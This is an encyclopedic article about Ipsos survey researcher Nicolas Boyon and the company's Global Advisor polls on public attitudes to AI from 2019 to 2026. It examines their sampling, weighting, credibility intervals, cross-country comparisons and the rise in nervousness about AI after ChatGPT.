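# Nicolas Boyon: career at Ipsos and work on its global AI surveys

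## Boyon's career and the Ipsos survey platform

Nicolas Boyon is a survey researcher known for work at Ipsos, a market research and polling company based in Paris. Between 2019 and 2023, Ipsos listed Boyon as the contact for questions about its international surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). Those surveys ran on Global Advisor, Ipsos's recurring, mostly online survey platform covering adults in about 30 countries. The company's website describes Boyon as its lead.

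Didier Truchot and Jean-Marc Lech founded Ipsos in 1975, according to Daily Research News' *Ipsos Hires New CEO, Truchot Moves to Chairman's Role* (2021). By 2022 the company had more than 18,000 employees in 90 markets and called itself the third-largest in its industry. Much of its business is advertising and marketing research for companies. Boyon's division, Public Affairs, conducts opinion polls, including some for the news agency Reuters.

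### The documented career

The earliest known mention of Boyon is from June 2013, when Reuters quoted "an Ipsos senior vice president" of that name on a 16-country poll about same-sex marriage. MyJoyOnline carried the story as *Support for gay marriage high in developed nations*. His rank stayed the same for the next ten years. In its July 2019 release on AI, Ipsos (2019) gave his title as "Senior Vice President, U.S., Ipsos Public Affairs". The title was "Senior Vice President, Public Affairs, U.S." in both the January 2022 release, Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022), and the July 2023 release, Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* (2023). The Indian news site ThePrint, reporting remarks Boyon made to CNN in 2023, called him "senior vice president of research and communications". That may be a journalist's paraphrase,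 since Ipsos used the Public Affairs title both before and after.

Ipsos's website labels Boyon "Senior Vice President and Ipsos Global Advisor Lead". In September 2026, the label appeared under the web version of the July 2019 release, Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019). It also appears under studies from January 2019 and June 2021, although the contact lines in those releases mention only Public Affairs. The site therefore seems to show the same stored profile on all of an author's pages, regardless of their date. If so, the label is good evidence that Boyon led Global Advisor at some point, but it doesn't show when the appointment began or whether Boyon still held the post in 2026.

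There appears to be no public biography of Boyon, and no public record of Boyon's education, earlier employers or any departure from Ipsos, or of when Boyon joined the company and how Boyon came to lead Global Advisor.

The person listed as a study's press contact answers for it in public, but somebody else may have written the questionnaire or the release. In January 2022 Ipsos listed Boyon beside Kate Silverstein, a media relations specialist, which suggests that Boyon was there to answer questions about the research and Silverstein to deal with the press. The July 2023 release names Boyon at the top of each page, but the contact at the end is an Australian public relations consultant, and the only person quoted is David Elliott, a director of Ipsos Australia.

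### Surveys on other subjects

Boyon's published remarks on public opinion are mostly about attitudes to gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. In the 2013 poll of 12,484 adults for Reuters, 52% supported full marriage rights for same-sex couples, 21% favoured legal recognition without marriage, 14% opposed any recognition and 13% were unsure. Boyon noted that a majority in each of the 16 countries favoured "some sort of legal recognition". In a passage of the story that Towleroad reproduced, Boyon said that Hungary, South Korea and Poland, where opposition was high, by and large "have the lowest percentage of people who report having" a gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender relative, colleague or friend.

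That correlation could arise because knowing gay people softens opinion, or because gay people keep quiet about their sexuality where opinion is hostile. Ipsos kept asking about such contact in later editions of the survey, which it publishes for Pride month. *LGBT+ Pride 2021 Global Survey points to a generation gap* (2021), which lists Boyon as an author and press contact, covered 19,069 people in 27 countries. The share with a gay or lesbian relative, friend or colleague ranged from 7% in Japan and South Korea to 66% in Brazil. The headline result was that 4% of people born since 1997 described themselves as transgender, non-binary or otherwise neither male nor female, compared with 1% of all adults.

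In 2023 Boyon told CNN that "we see an increase compared to two years ago in the proportion" of people with such a relative, friend or co-worker. Support for same-sex marriage had grown between 2013 and 2021 in 13 of the 15 countries with data for both years. But Ipsos (2023) reported that it had since levelled off or fallen in many countries, so contact alone does not explain the trend.

Boyon was also the press contact for Ipsos' *What makes people happiest* (2022), in which 67% of adults across 30 countries called themselves happy. The Netherlands (86%) and Australia (85%) ranked highest. Boyon and a colleague, Sean Simpson, presented a 32-country edition of the survey in an Ipsos webinar aimed partly at consumer brands. In March 2026, after Boyon's last documented involvement in the series, Ipsos (2026) published a 29-country edition in which an average of 74% called themselves happy.

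### The partnership with the World Economic Forum

Global Advisor began covering AI through a partnership between Ipsos and the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. In January 2019, the two organisations launched a programme to track public understanding and acceptance of new technologies, and planned to release findings every six months. The first two studies used one round of interviews with 18,813 adults in 26 countries, conducted in October and November 2018.

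Boyon and Henri Wallard, Ipsos's deputy chief executive, were the listed contacts for a survey on data privacy. *Ignorance and Distrust Prevail about What Companies and Governments Do* (Ipsos, 2019) reported that 35% of adults had a good idea of how much personal data companies held about them, and 32% had a good idea of what companies did with it. For national and local authorities, the figures were 27% and 23%. While 59% trusted healthcare providers to handle their data, 39% trusted national governments and 20% trusted foreign governments. Some 67% would be more comfortable sharing data with a company that was clear about how it would use the data. The American web version, published under the same title, lists Boyon as an author after Clifford Young, the president of Public Affairs in the United States.

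The companion study, Ipsos' *Global Citizens & Automation* (2019), is the closest thing to a forerunner of the AI surveys, though it does not name Boyon. Among workers, 30% agreed that automation was putting their current job at risk and 35% disagreed. Ipsos also asked about seven automated technologies, including robots, drones, chatbots and voice assistants. On average across the seven, 64% of people in China and 62% in India thought the technologies had a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 22% in Germany and France. The later AI results show a similar divide between emerging and high-income countries.

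The first AI poll followed in July 2019, roughly on the half-yearly schedule. Ipsos and the Forum presented it at the Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. By the time Ipsos formally announced the partnership in January 2020 (Ipsos, 2020), Global Advisor was running monthly in 28 countries and had covered subjects as varied as aviation and social mobility for the Forum.

Much of the agenda then shifted to the pandemic. Boyon was the contact for *Three in four adults globally say they’d get a vaccine for COVID-19* (2020), an Ipsos survey of 19,519 adults in 27 countries conducted in July and August 2020, before any vaccine was generally available. On average, 74% agreed that they would get a vaccine, though only half of those agreed strongly. Agreement was highest in China (97%) and lowest in Russia (54%). Among people who did not intend to be vaccinated, 56% were worried about side effects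 and 29% doubted that a vaccine would work. Ipsos' *World Economic Forum* page also lists surveys on economic recovery, the move of higher education online, and the effect of ethnic origin on opportunity, as well as the second AI survey, of January 2022.

### How Ipsos draws and weights the samples

The AI surveys followed the same procedure as these other studies, starting with people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. Ipsos' *Appointment of Alexandre Boissy as Deputy Chief Executive Officer* puts the number of these panellists at more than six million. In a telephone poll that dials numbers at random, the pollster can work out the chance of selecting each person with a telephone. The pollster can't do this with an opt-in panel, because some adults have no internet connection, most never join a panel, and nobody knows how likely the rest were to end up in a given sample.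 In 2012, Ipsos' *Our Brave New World* described one remedy, which was to blend several panels with other sources, such as social media and rewards sites, to reduce the effect of any one source's bias.

Ipsos made an exception to its online method in India, where it interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online for the 2023 AI survey.

For the January 2022 survey, Ipsos sought about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries and about 500 in each of 17 others, or roughly 19,500 in total. The release gives the total as 19,504 in its opening and 19,054 in its note on method. The first figure is probably correct, since it is closer to the sum of the country targets. Participants were aged 16 to 74 in most countries and 18 to 74 in the United States, Canada, Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey. In the 2018 round on privacy and automation, the upper age limit was 64.

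Ipsos then weights each national sample to match the latest census. If people under 35 make up 30% of a country's adults but 40% of its sample, each of their answers counts as 0.75 (30 divided by 40), and each answer from an older person counts as about 1.17 (70 divided by 60). This corrects the balance between groups but not differences within a group. If the 60-year-olds who join online panels are keener on technology than other 60-year-olds, the weighted result will still overstate enthusiasm for technology.

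Ipsos acknowledges a larger problem in countries where its online samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and it asks readers to treat those results as the views of a "connected" population. In January 2022, the 28 countries divided as follows.

| How Ipsos describes the sample | Countries |
|---|---|
| Representative of adults under 75 | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, United States |
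| Connected population | Brazil, Chile, mainland China, Colombia, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |

According to the automation study, Ipsos divided countries by internet access in 2019, treating its results as reflecting the general population where about 60% of people or more had access. The lists have since changed. In 2023 Ipsos described its Indian sample separately, as representing a large part of the country's urban population, and left Ireland out of both groups, apparently by oversight.

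Oliver Cann, head of strategic communications at the Forum, said in the January 2020 announcement that the partnership let the Forum reach "the general population in a robust and representative way". By Ipsos's own account, its samples did not represent the general population in China, India, Brazil and the other connected countries. These include most of the countries where enthusiasm for AI is highest, so some of the gap between China and France may be a gap between well-off Chinese city dwellers and the French public as a whole, though the surveys cannot show how much.

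### The global country average

The "global" figure in a Global Advisor release is the mean of the national results, with each country counted equally. Two results from January 2022 show what that does. Asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 78% agreed in China and 33% in the Netherlands. With equal weights the average is

(78 + 33) / 2 = 55.5%.

China has about 1.41 billion people and the Netherlands about 17.5 million. Weighting by population gives

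(1,410 × 78 + 17.5 × 33) / 1,427.5 ≈ 77.4%,

which is practically the Chinese result. Neither figure is wrong. The first describes the average country of the pair and the second the average person, or would do if the Chinese sample represented all Chinese adults.

Ipsos now states that its average is not adjusted for population and "is not intended to suggest a total result". Its headlines have been less precise. The July 2019 release opens with "Four in ten adults across the world", which most readers would take to mean four in ten of the world's adults, not an average of countries. An equal-weight average also changes when countries join or leave the survey, even if nobody changes their mind. Ipsos therefore used only the 24 countries that took part in both its 2022 and 2023 AI surveys to measure change between them.

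### The credibility interval

Ipsos publishes a range of uncertainty with its results, ±3.5 percentage points for a country with 1,000 respondents and ±5.0 points for one with 500. It calls this range a credibility interval because the usual margin of error assumes a random sample. Ipsos' 2012 note *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling* describes the method. The note's listed contact is Sean Simpson, who later gave the happiness webinar with Boyon.

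The calculation is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a prior belief about the unknown quantity and updates it with data. Let θ be the true share of a population that would answer yes, and y the number who answer yes in a sample of n people.

1. The prior belief about θ is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Ipsos sets both to 1, which makes every value of θ from 0 to 100% equally likely in advance.
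2. After the survey, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1. For a large sample it is close to a normal curve centred on p = y/n, with variance p(1 − p)/n.
3. Ipsos wants one figure for all questions, so it takes the worst case. The variance is greatest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25/n.
4. Weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. Ipsos allows for this with a design effect of 1.3, a factor that multiplies the variance. In effect 1,000 weighted interviews carry as much information as 769 unweighted ones.
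5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so its half-width is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.3 / n).

The formula gives 3.53 points for n = 1,000 and 5.00 for n = 500. The design effect accounts for both published figures, and the formula also matches the figures Ipsos lists for the other six sample sizes, from 100 to 2,000.

| Sample size | Without design effect | With design effect of 1.3 | Ipsos's figure |
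|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 4.38 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.80 | 11.17 | 11.2 |

In the 2020 vaccination survey and the 2021 Pride survey, Ipsos gave inconsistent intervals of ±3.5 points for 1,000 people and ±4.8 for 500. Halving a sample widens the interval by a factor of about 1.41 (√2), so a figure that rounds to 3.5 implies at least 4.9 for the smaller sample, and no single design effect produces both numbers. By January 2022, the figure for 500 people was ±5.0 again.

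Ipsos's note describes the Bayesian approach as drawing on a "knowledge base" of past surveys, election results and expert judgement, but none of that enters the published figure. The prior is flat because a and b are both set to 1, so the result is numerically the same as the classical margin of error for a random sample with the same design effect. But Ipsos has to justify it with a different assumption, that once it has corrected for known biases, people's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to the opinions it is measuring. This is a demanding assumption for a survey about technology that recruits its participants online.

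The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, made the general objection in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012). Robert Santos, Trent Buskirk and Andrew Gelman prepared the statement; Gelman is also a co-author of the textbook that Ipsos cites for its method. They accepted the Bayesian approach as legitimate, but worried that the interval holds only if the model behind it holds, that the model is not easy to check, and that an online poll could therefore look more accurate than it is. Ipsos called the statement "fair, balanced, and agile", agreed that online samples suffer from self-selection and gaps in coverage, and replied that it tries to correct for both in its design and weighting. It added that all surveys have such biases, and AAPOR had itself conceded that random samples suffer from heavy non-response. AAPOR's *Margin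 of Sampling Error* (2023) repeats that this older measure does not apply to opt-in online surveys.

Random error hardly affects the large contrasts in the AI surveys. With samples of 1,000 in China and 500 in the Netherlands, the margin of error for the difference between the two countries is about ±6 points, and the gap on benefits and drawbacks was 45 points. The margin for the 28-country average is about ±0.8 points if the national samples are independent. Bias does not shrink in this way as samples are added. The ±3.5-point margin for China applies only to the connected population that Ipsos reached, and does not limit how far the rest of the country might differ from it.

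## The AI surveys for the World Economic Forum, 2019 to 2022

The partnership with the World Economic Forum produced two main surveys on AI, published in July 2019 and January 2022. Boyon was the press contact for both. The first was a short poll on worry about AI and its regulation. The second covered how people expected AI to affect their lives, and its main finding was that people in emerging countries were much more favourable to AI than people in rich ones.

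### The July 2019 poll

Ipsos surveyed 20,107 adults in 27 countries. It defined AI as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines, especially computer systems" and asked respondents how much they agreed or disagreed with four statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of AI should be regulated more strictly than it is now | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| I am worried about the use of AI | 41% | 32% | 27% |
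| The government's use of AI should be restricted more strictly than it is now | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| AI should be banned altogether | 19% | 33% | 48% |

About a third of people chose the middle answer each time. Some may have considered AI and felt neutral, while others may have had no opinion, and the figures don't show how many were in each group. Strong feelings were less common. On worry, 14% strongly agreed and 11% strongly disagreed. Opinion was most lopsided on a ban, which 24% strongly opposed and 7% strongly supported.

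Views hardly varied by age, income or education. The share who were worried was 42% among the least educated and 41% among the most educated, and 40% among people under 35 and 42% among those aged 50 and over. Women (44%) were slightly more likely to be worried than men (39%). The main exception was opposition to a ban, which rose from 43% among the least educated to 54% among the most educated and varied similarly by income. Ipsos left this out of its commentary.

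All four statements were critical of AI. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In this poll, that tendency would have raised every measure of concern.

In Ipsos' *Global Citizens OK with Government Use of AI and Facial Recognition* (2019), published that September with Boyon again as the contact, people chose between three positions on their government's use of these technologies to maintain order. Some 65% would allow it only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation, 19% would allow as much as needed even at the expense of privacy, and 16% would never allow it. Strict regulation was the compromise between two extremes here, and people often pick the compromise, which may partly explain why support for regulation was so much higher than the 40% in July. National differences did not closely follow wealth. Support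 for unlimited use was highest in India (32%) and Sweden (30%).

The September release also helps settle a discrepancy in the July one, which gives the interview dates as 19 April–3 May 2019 in its opening but 24 May–7 June in its note on method. The September release covers the same countries except Saudi Arabia and gives the later dates and a sample of 19,106. That is 1,001 fewer people than in July, about one national sample, so both releases probably drew on the same interviews and the later dates are probably right. A copy of the September release in Focus on Travel News' *Citizens are OK with Government Use of AI and Facial Recognition* even gives the July total of 20,107.

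### The January 2022 survey

Ipsos ran the next survey in 28 countries between 19 November and 3 December 2021. It asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" rather than AI in general, and now defined AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the full results, beginning with eight statements.

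| Statement, shortened | Agree |
|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 64% |
| AI products will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 60% |
| AI products make my life easier | 60% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% |
| I know which types of products use AI | 50% |
| I trust companies that use AI as much as other companies | 50% |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 49% |
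| AI products make me nervous | 39% |

Ipsos described trust in companies that use AI as highly correlated with familiarity. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, concluded from this in the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) that people must understand AI in order to trust it. The relationship across the 28 countries was moderate, with the share of people who said they understood AI accounting for about a third of the national variation in trust (R² = 0.343). Americans were more likely than Italians to claim a good understanding of AI (63% against 42%) but less likely to trust the companies (35% against 48%). The survey measured only what people believed they understood, and a correlation between countries cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them trust it.

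Ipsos then listed 13 areas of life and asked whether more AI would make each of them better or worse for people and their families. Education and entertainment tied for first, with 77% expecting improvement. Employment divided people almost evenly, with 47% expecting improvement, and freedom and legal rights came last at 37%. The share expecting improvement in employment ranged from 19% in South Korea and Turkey to 74% in Peru. For freedom and legal rights, it ranged from 15% in the Netherlands to 75% in China and Saudi Arabia, where some people may hesitate to give a pollster a negative answer.

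The World Economic Forum claimed, based on the last of these averages, that a majority of people "are concerned" about AI's impact on fundamental freedoms and rights. That goes beyond the published figures, which give only the share who answered "better". People who did not choose that answer may have expected harm or had no view. When Ipsos asked which areas AI would change most, only 13% chose freedom and legal rights, while 35% chose education and 32% chose employment.

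The documents for this survey also contain small errors. In the release's note on method, Ipsos gave the total as 19,054, probably by swapping two digits, since it used 19,504 throughout the full results and that figure fits the national samples. The Forum copied the mistake into its own note. Ipsos also gave the credibility interval for 500 people as ±4.8 points in the full results but ±5.0 in the release.

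### Worry in 2019 and nervousness in 2021

The global average was 41% worried in 2019 and 39% nervous in 2021, which might suggest that concern eased slightly. The difference is larger than its margin of error, which is about ±1.1 points, given a margin of about ±0.8 for each average. The choice of countries also makes little difference, because the 2021 list only added the Netherlands, whose 36% barely moves the average.

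The 2019 and 2021 results are hard to compare because Ipsos asked about different things. A person can worry about the use of AI by armies or police forces and feel relaxed about a voice assistant. "Worried" also suggests a judgement about consequences, whereas "nervous" is closer to a feeling. In 2019 the statement about worry appeared alongside three others critical of AI, while in 2021 the statement about nervousness was the only unfavourable one of eight. The 2019 scale had a middle answer, which 32% of people chose, but the published results for 2021 give only the share who agreed. Any of these changes could move a result by more than two points. Ipsos did repeat the nervousness statement word for word in 2023, so the 2021 and 2023 results can support a claim about a trend.

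The full results for 2021 contain nothing on regulation or a ban. If Ipsos asked about either, it did not publish the answers. The surveys therefore provide only one reading of public demand for regulation before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the one from 2019, and no comparable figures to set against it. The July 2019 release also had no results by country, so these surveys cannot show whether the countries keenest on AI in 2021 were also the least interested in controlling it.

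### The divide between emerging and high-income countries

In January 2022, Ipsos and the World Economic Forum both led with the finding that people in emerging countries viewed AI products more favourably than people in richer ones. In China 78% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in these products, as did 76% in Saudi Arabia and 71% in India, compared with 35% in the United States, 32% in Canada and 31% in France. Ipsos did not list the countries it counted as emerging. Under the International Monetary Fund's classification, 15 of the 28 countries surveyed are emerging, and on average 62% of people in them saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 41% in the other 13. South Korea is the clearest exception among the rich countries, at 62%.

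One objection is that Ipsos reached only the "connected" population in 12 of the 15 emerging countries, all but Argentina, Hungary and Poland. Averaging Ipsos's national results separately for those 12 countries and the other three gives a rough test of this objection.

| Average of national results | 12 emerging countries, connected samples | Argentina, Hungary and Poland | 13 high-income countries |
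|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks | 65% | 51% | 41% |
| Trust companies that use AI as much as others | 61% | 51% | 40% |
| AI will make life better (mean of 13 areas) | 68% | 61% | 50% |
| AI products make me nervous | 41% | 31% | 39% |

Argentina, Hungary and Poland fall between the other groups on all three favourable measures, as one would expect if the divide were real and the connected samples exaggerated it. But these are only three countries, and two are in the European Union, so they may differ from China or India for other reasons.

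Education can explain some of the exaggeration. Across all countries, 59% of the most educated people saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated. If graduates made up 70% of a sample but 20% of the population, and the underrepresented people were all from the least educated group, the sample would overstate the result by 0.5 × 14 = 7 points, compared with a gap of 47 points between China and France. Other differences, such as living in a city or spending a lot of time online, could add to the exaggeration, but Ipsos did not publish results for them.

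The other objection is acquiescence. If people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any survey statement, those countries will look keener on AI in a survey made up mostly of favourable statements. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how questions are framed, and list response bias among the caveats. They also found that people in China and India are often more positive than people in the United States and Britain, though this agreement between surveys means little if they share the same bias.

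The statement about nervousness helps check whether people were agreeing with every statement, since they would then also agree that AI makes them nervous. India (53%), South Africa (52%) and Saudi Arabia (51%) were favourable to AI but also among the most nervous countries, which fits that explanation. China does not fit it, because 78% of respondents there saw more benefits than drawbacks and only 30% were nervous.

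A simple model can estimate how much acquiescence might matter. Suppose that a country with d points more optimism has d points less nervousness, and that acquiescence adds b points to agreement with every statement in the emerging countries. The emerging countries were about 21 points ahead on benefits, so d + b = 21. Both groups averaged 39% on nervousness, so b − d = 0. Each is then about 10.5 points, and acquiescence accounts for half of the divide. The first assumption is doubtful, because people can sincerely find a technology both useful and unnerving. If many do, acquiescence accounts for a smaller share.

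The 2021 results on nervousness also resemble later answers to a different question. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, called the dangers of AI "very serious" in both India and the United States, as did 39% in South Africa and 34% in Australia. The figure was about 13% in China and similar in Italy and Japan. In the Ipsos survey, nervousness had been above 50% in each of the first four countries and at 30% or below in the other three. People's answers therefore seem to reflect real national differences in concern, which do not match the divide between rich and emerging countries.

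The questions on 13 areas of life provide further evidence, because people had to choose "better" or "worse" and could not simply agree. On average, 67% chose "better" in the emerging countries and 50% in the high-income countries. This gap is smaller than the one on benefits and drawbacks but still wide.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found the same divide using different questions. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG helped pay for the survey, and the university team ran it independently. Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

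| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 38% |
| Optimistic about AI | 82% | 61% |
| Worried about AI | 56% | 64% |
| Concerned about its risks | 78% | 79% |

The question on benefits and risks is the most useful comparison. Gillespie and colleagues asked people to rate the two against each other, from risks strongly outweighing benefits to benefits strongly outweighing risks, so people who tend to agree with survey statements had no statement to agree with. Across the 25 countries in both studies, emerging and high-income countries differed by about 11 points on this question, compared with 21 points on the Ipsos statement.

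Acquiescence could explain the smaller gap, but so could the three years between the surveys. Gillespie and colleagues had asked the same question in 17 countries in late 2022, for an earlier study by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia. By the later survey, the share who thought that benefits outweighed risks had fallen from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. The 2022 figure for India is nearly the same as the 71% Ipsos had found a year earlier with its agree-or-disagree statement, so the form of the question seems to have made little difference, at least in India.

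Gillespie and colleagues do less to answer the objection about connected samples, because they also recruited from online panels. In India 87% of their sample had a degree, and in China 76%. The differences between emerging and advanced economies held when they controlled for age and education, but such controls, like weighting, cannot correct for people the panels never reached.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that AI offers greater relative benefits in emerging economies, for instance by speeding up economic progress. This is plausible, and people there did report more benefits from using it, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether the enthusiasm or the benefits came first.

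Their results on regulation partly replace what Ipsos dropped after 2019. 70% agreed that AI regulation was needed, with a majority in every country except India (48%). In emerging economies, 55% of people thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate, compared with 37% in advanced ones. So people in the countries keenest on AI do seem to feel less need for new controls. The 70% figure does not show that demand has grown since 2019, because someone content with today's rules could agree that regulation is needed but oppose making it stricter.

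The pattern appears to reverse in the world's poorest countries, none of which Ipsos or the Melbourne team surveyed. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In 2021 it covered 125,000 people in 121 countries. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 57% of respondents in Eastern Asia expected help and 13% expected harm. Its *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that more than half in Eastern Africa expected harm. In Southern Asia, where India is by far the largest country, more people expected harm than help.

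The results for Latin America are just as hard to reconcile with Ipsos's. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) analysed the 2019 round of the same poll and found that 49% of people there expected AI to be mostly harmful, slightly more than in North America (47%). Yet in the 2021 Ipsos survey, the share answering "better" averaged at least 70% across the 13 areas of life in each of the six Latin American countries. The two polls differ in their samples and in the countries they cover. Ipsos also asked about people's own families over the next few years, while the other poll asked about the whole country over the next 20. Someone may well expect AI to help their children learn and still fear its effect on the country.

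## The 2023 survey and the AI Monitor, 2023 to 2026

Ipsos ran its next AI survey between 26 May and 9 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and interviewed 22,816 adults in 31 countries. The survey repeated seven of the eight statements from late 2021, including the one about nervousness, and added three, on excitement, discrimination and personal data.

### Results of the 2023 survey

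On average, 52% of people agreed that AI products and services made them nervous, and 54% agreed that they made them excited. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) led with the nervousness figure. People answered the two statements separately, so many may have felt both. Nervousness stayed between 51% and 54% across groups by sex, age, income and education, while excitement ranged from 64% in Generation Z to 38% among baby boomers.

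According to Ipsos' *What The Future Intelligence*, people who had to choose between worry and wonder chose worry by about two to one. That ratio is far from the global averages but close to the American results in the 2023 survey, where 63% were nervous and 36% excited.

According to the release's subtitle, one in three workers expected AI "to lead to the loss of their current job". Ipsos had asked whether AI was likely to replace their current job in the next five years, and 36% of the 14,782 workers surveyed thought so, ranging from 17% in Sweden to 69% in Thailand. But only 16% of workers expected AI to make their job worse, while 37% expected it to make their job better. In Thailand 66% expected improvement, almost as many as expected AI to replace their job. Some people may have taken "replace" to mean that AI would do their present tasks and leave them with better ones, so the 36%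 is a poor measure of how many feared unemployment. Respondents were gloomier about the job market, which 36% expected to get worse and 32% expected to improve.

Half of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, from 72% in Thailand to 32% in France, Japan and the United States. The differences only loosely matched the divide between emerging and high-income countries. For example, trust was higher in Italy (59%) than in Chile (44%) or Argentina (45%).

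### The rise in nervousness

The published average for nervousness rose 13 points, from 39% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Part of the increase came from a change in the countries surveyed. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out, and Indonesia, Ireland, New Zealand, Romania, Singapore and Thailand joined. Ipsos therefore compared 24 countries that were in both surveys and found a rise of 12 points. It left out India, which also took part both times, presumably because interviews there had switched from online to mostly face-to-face.

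Averaging the national results separately shows how the two figures differ.

| Average share who were nervous | Late 2021 | May–June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 countries in the comparison | 39.0% | 50.7% | +11.6 points |
| Other countries (4 in 2021, 7 in 2023) | 40.5% | 55.9% | Not comparable |
| All countries (28 in 2021, 31 in 2023) | 39.3% | 51.8% | +12.6 points |

The countries outside the comparison pulled the 2023 average up, especially Ireland and New Zealand, where more than 60% were nervous. If nobody in the 24 countries had changed their mind, the average for all countries would still have gone from 39% to about 43%. Using the published averages causes an error of only about a point here, but it takes the second calculation to find that out. Ipsos mixed the two up in *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), its full report on the survey, where the summary puts the rise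 at 13 points and the table of changes gives 12.

The increase is much larger than the margin of error for the 24-country comparison, which is about ±1.3 points. Nervousness rose in all 24 countries, from 1 point in South Africa to 24 in Italy. The margin for a change in one country is about ±5 points with samples of 1,000 and ±7 with samples of 500, so the increases in South Africa, Japan, Spain, Colombia and Turkey could each be noise. But if nervousness were equally likely to rise or fall in each country, the chance of it rising in all 24 would be about one in 17 million.

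A change in the questionnaire could still have moved every country in the same direction. In 2021 Ipsos put a definition of AI before the statements, but the question as printed in 2023 has none. Ipsos also added a statement about excitement alongside the one about nervousness. The results cannot show whether either change mattered, but an effect of 12 points would be surprising when the wording of the nervousness statement stayed the same.

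### ChatGPT as a possible cause

The two surveys took place about a year before ChatGPT's release and six months after it, so they cannot show when in those 18 months nervousness rose. A steady climb that began before the release would have produced the same two figures as a sudden jump after it. There was also no comparison group of countries that ChatGPT had not reached. The published results include no question about ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether people who had used or heard of it were more nervous than others.

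Later surveys fit a single shift in nervousness between late 2021 and mid-2023 better than a steady climb. If nervousness had kept rising at the average rate of those 18 months, it would have reached about 58% in the same 24 countries by spring 2024 and 65% by spring 2025, but it was 50% and 52%. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate to explain the shift, though image generators and other AI products also appeared in those months, and a lot of news about AI followed.

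Responses to the other statements in 2023 suggest that people were reacting to news rather than personal experience. In the 24 countries, the share who expected AI products to change their daily life profoundly within three to five years rose by 7 points, but the share who said this had already happened rose by only 1 point. The share who knew which products used AI also rose by 1 point, and the share who agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 3 points. People had apparently come to see AI as more important, for both good and ill, before it had much effect on their own lives.

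### The handover to Matt Carmichael

Ipsos published the 2023 survey in several documents that listed different contacts. The global release of 10 July lists only Matt Carmichael, then a senior vice president in marketing and communications in the United States. The Australian release, published the next day, has Boyon's contact details at the top of every page. Boyon is also the only contact in the full report. The most likely explanation is that Carmichael handled publicity and Boyon handled questions about the research, though Ipsos did not describe the division of work.

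These July 2023 documents are the last in the AI series known to name Boyon. Carmichael signed the introduction to the next edition, the *AI Monitor 2024* (Ipsos, 2024), and was its only contact. The contact page has the placeholder "XXXX" in place of Carmichael's title. Carmichael had the same two roles in the following year's edition (Ipsos, 2025).

The 2024 introduction listed Carmichael under "Global Trends & Foresight", and the 2025 introduction under "Consumer Trends Thought Leadership". The questionnaire also moved toward consumer topics. In 2025 Ipsos asked whether people would trust a brand more or less if it used AI to improve product images, and whether they preferred advertisements made by humans. Carmichael used part of that year's introduction to discuss what the findings meant for brands. Boyon, by contrast, had worked in Public Affairs, the polling division. None of this explains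 why the contact changed. Ipsos may have reorganised the work, or Boyon may have moved to other surveys.

Ipsos also changed how it described the earlier surveys. In 2024 it called the 2023 survey the "second instalment" of the AI Monitor, which makes the 2022 survey with the World Economic Forum the first and leaves out the 2019 poll.

### The AI Monitor from 2024 to 2026

Ipsos kept the wording of the main statements, so the AI Monitor is useful for following opinion over time. Each statement begins "Products and services using artificial intelligence" and continues with "make me nervous", "make me excited", "have more benefits than drawbacks" or "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3-5 years".

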